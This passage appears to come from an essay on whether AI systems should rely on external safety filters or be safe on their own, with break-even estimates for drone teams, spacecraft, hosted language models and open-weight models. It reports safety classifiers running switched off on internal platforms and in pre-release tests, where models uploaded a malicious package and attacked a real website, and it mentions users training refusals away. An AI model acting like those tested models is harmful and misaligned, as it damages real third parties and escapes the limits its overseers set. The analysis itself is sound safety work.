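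If the safeguard is missing in 1% of dockings, the share is below both break-even shares in the table. Yet over 100 dockings, the reliant agent would have a 48% chance of at least one crash, compared with 7% for the self-sufficient agent. These figures assume that every failure without the safeguard is a crash and that no crashes happen with it on.

If the operator accepts at most one crash in 1,000 dockings, the safeguard can be missing in up to 0.15% of dockings with the reliant agent or 1.4% with the self-sufficient one. Confirming the 0.15% limit would take about 2,000 checks without finding a lapse. An operator with few spacecraft will never collect that many, so the self-sufficient agent is the better choice even though it takes longer to dock. The safeguard should still stay on.

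### A drone team

For a drone team, the gain from relying on the filter depends heavily on how well the self-sufficient policy has been trained. In the hardest three-drone setting, the distilled policy from Gadipudi and colleagues reached 93.4% of goals without a filter, while the filter itself reaches only about 95% in these crowded scenes.

Assume that the reliant policy also reaches 95% of goals with the filter on, that the distilled policy still reaches 93.4%, and that neither collides. *G* is then 1.6 percentage points. Without the filter, the reliant policy collides in almost every episode. If a collision cancels the whole value of an episode, the break-even share is 1.7%. If the loss is ten times as large because the collision destroys drones, the share falls to 0.16%. A distilled policy trained with less weight on copying the filter reached 97.9% of goals in the same setting, so reliance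 offers no gain over that policy.

Real drone flights in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) seem to show a much larger gain. Three Crazyflie drones had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. With the filter active, a policy trained with it finished in 12.95 seconds, while one trained without it took 25.29 seconds because a drone missed a waypoint and had to go round again.

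Over 100 simulated episodes on the same course, the average saving was only 11%. It was 8% when compared with a policy trained without the filter but with the same penalty for crowding. On the training layout, that policy was as fast as the filter-trained one. All these tests kept the filter on, so they don't measure *L*, and the break-even share remains unknown until someone runs the on/off test.

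Their filter's guarantee also covers only pairs of drones, not three or more meeting at once, and an availability log would not show this gap. On the waypoint course, a drone had more than one other drone within the potential conflict range in 10.8% of the recorded data. Some of this time should count as time without a safeguard, because the guarantee does not cover it. Counting all of it would be too pessimistic, since no simulated drone that started safely broke the separation limit.

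Failing closed is simple for a drone that can hover, provided the other drones avoid it. The same study simulates air taxis that must fly at 30 metres per second or more to stay in the air. They cannot stop when a safeguard fails, so each one needs another safe manoeuvre or a policy that can avoid collisions without the safeguard.

### A hosted language model

Suppose a company wants its model to refuse fewer requests and plans to rely on a classifier to stop the dangerous ones. The numbers here are all assumptions. The service receives a million requests a day. A model that relies on the classifier answers 5,000 more legitimate requests a day than a model designed to be safe on its own, but without the classifier it would also answer 100 more harmful ones. Each harmful answer does as much damage as 10,000 legitimate answers do good.

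Without a classifier, the extra harm would be as bad as losing a million legitimate answers a day, so reliance is worth it only if fewer than 0.5% of harmful requests get past the classifier. For this system, *q* has to be the share of harmful requests that get through, not the share of time the classifier is down. A classifier that is down at random for 0.1% of the day would stay under the 0.5% limit, but not if it also misses 1% of harmful requests.

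The company also has to count uses outside its public product, which may lack the same protection. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models deployed inside an AI company could lack any of the safeguards that outside customers get. Anthropic provides three examples:

- **A platform without the filters.** According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the blocking classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.
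- **Approved exceptions.** Anthropic states in its safeguards plan that some users can access models whose output the classifiers do not restrict.
- **Tests before release.** The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations that ran without the cyber safeguards of released products. A configuration error connected the models to the real internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

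These cases show that a hosted model can regularly run without its public safeguards, even though the company controls both. Anyone who estimated *q* from the public service alone would have missed all 133 million exchanges. However, the cases can't be used to estimate what share of harmful requests escapes the classifiers, because contractors and testers are not necessarily attackers.

With a break-even share as low as 0.5%, the company should keep training the model to refuse harmful requests and run the classifier as well. It could reconsider if the gain were much larger, or if attacks on every route showed that almost nothing got through.

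### An open-weight model

People who plan to misuse an open-weight model can leave out the classifier, so for them *q* is close to 1. With the numbers from the hosted example, the developer would need a working safeguard to stop 99.5% of harmful requests.

That comparison overstates the benefit of the self-sufficient model, because skilled users can train its refusals away. *L* should therefore include only the harm that trained refusals would prevent. If that is a tenth of the harm in the hosted example, the break-even share rises to 5%, but it now covers only requests from people who would not or could not remove the refusals. The developer would need a working classifier to check 95% of those people's harmful requests, on computers it cannot inspect.

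A developer who can't measure that share should train the model to refuse harmful requests on its own and offer the classifier as an extra safeguard. The developer must decide whether to publish the weights based on what the model could do if someone removed both the refusal training and the classifier.
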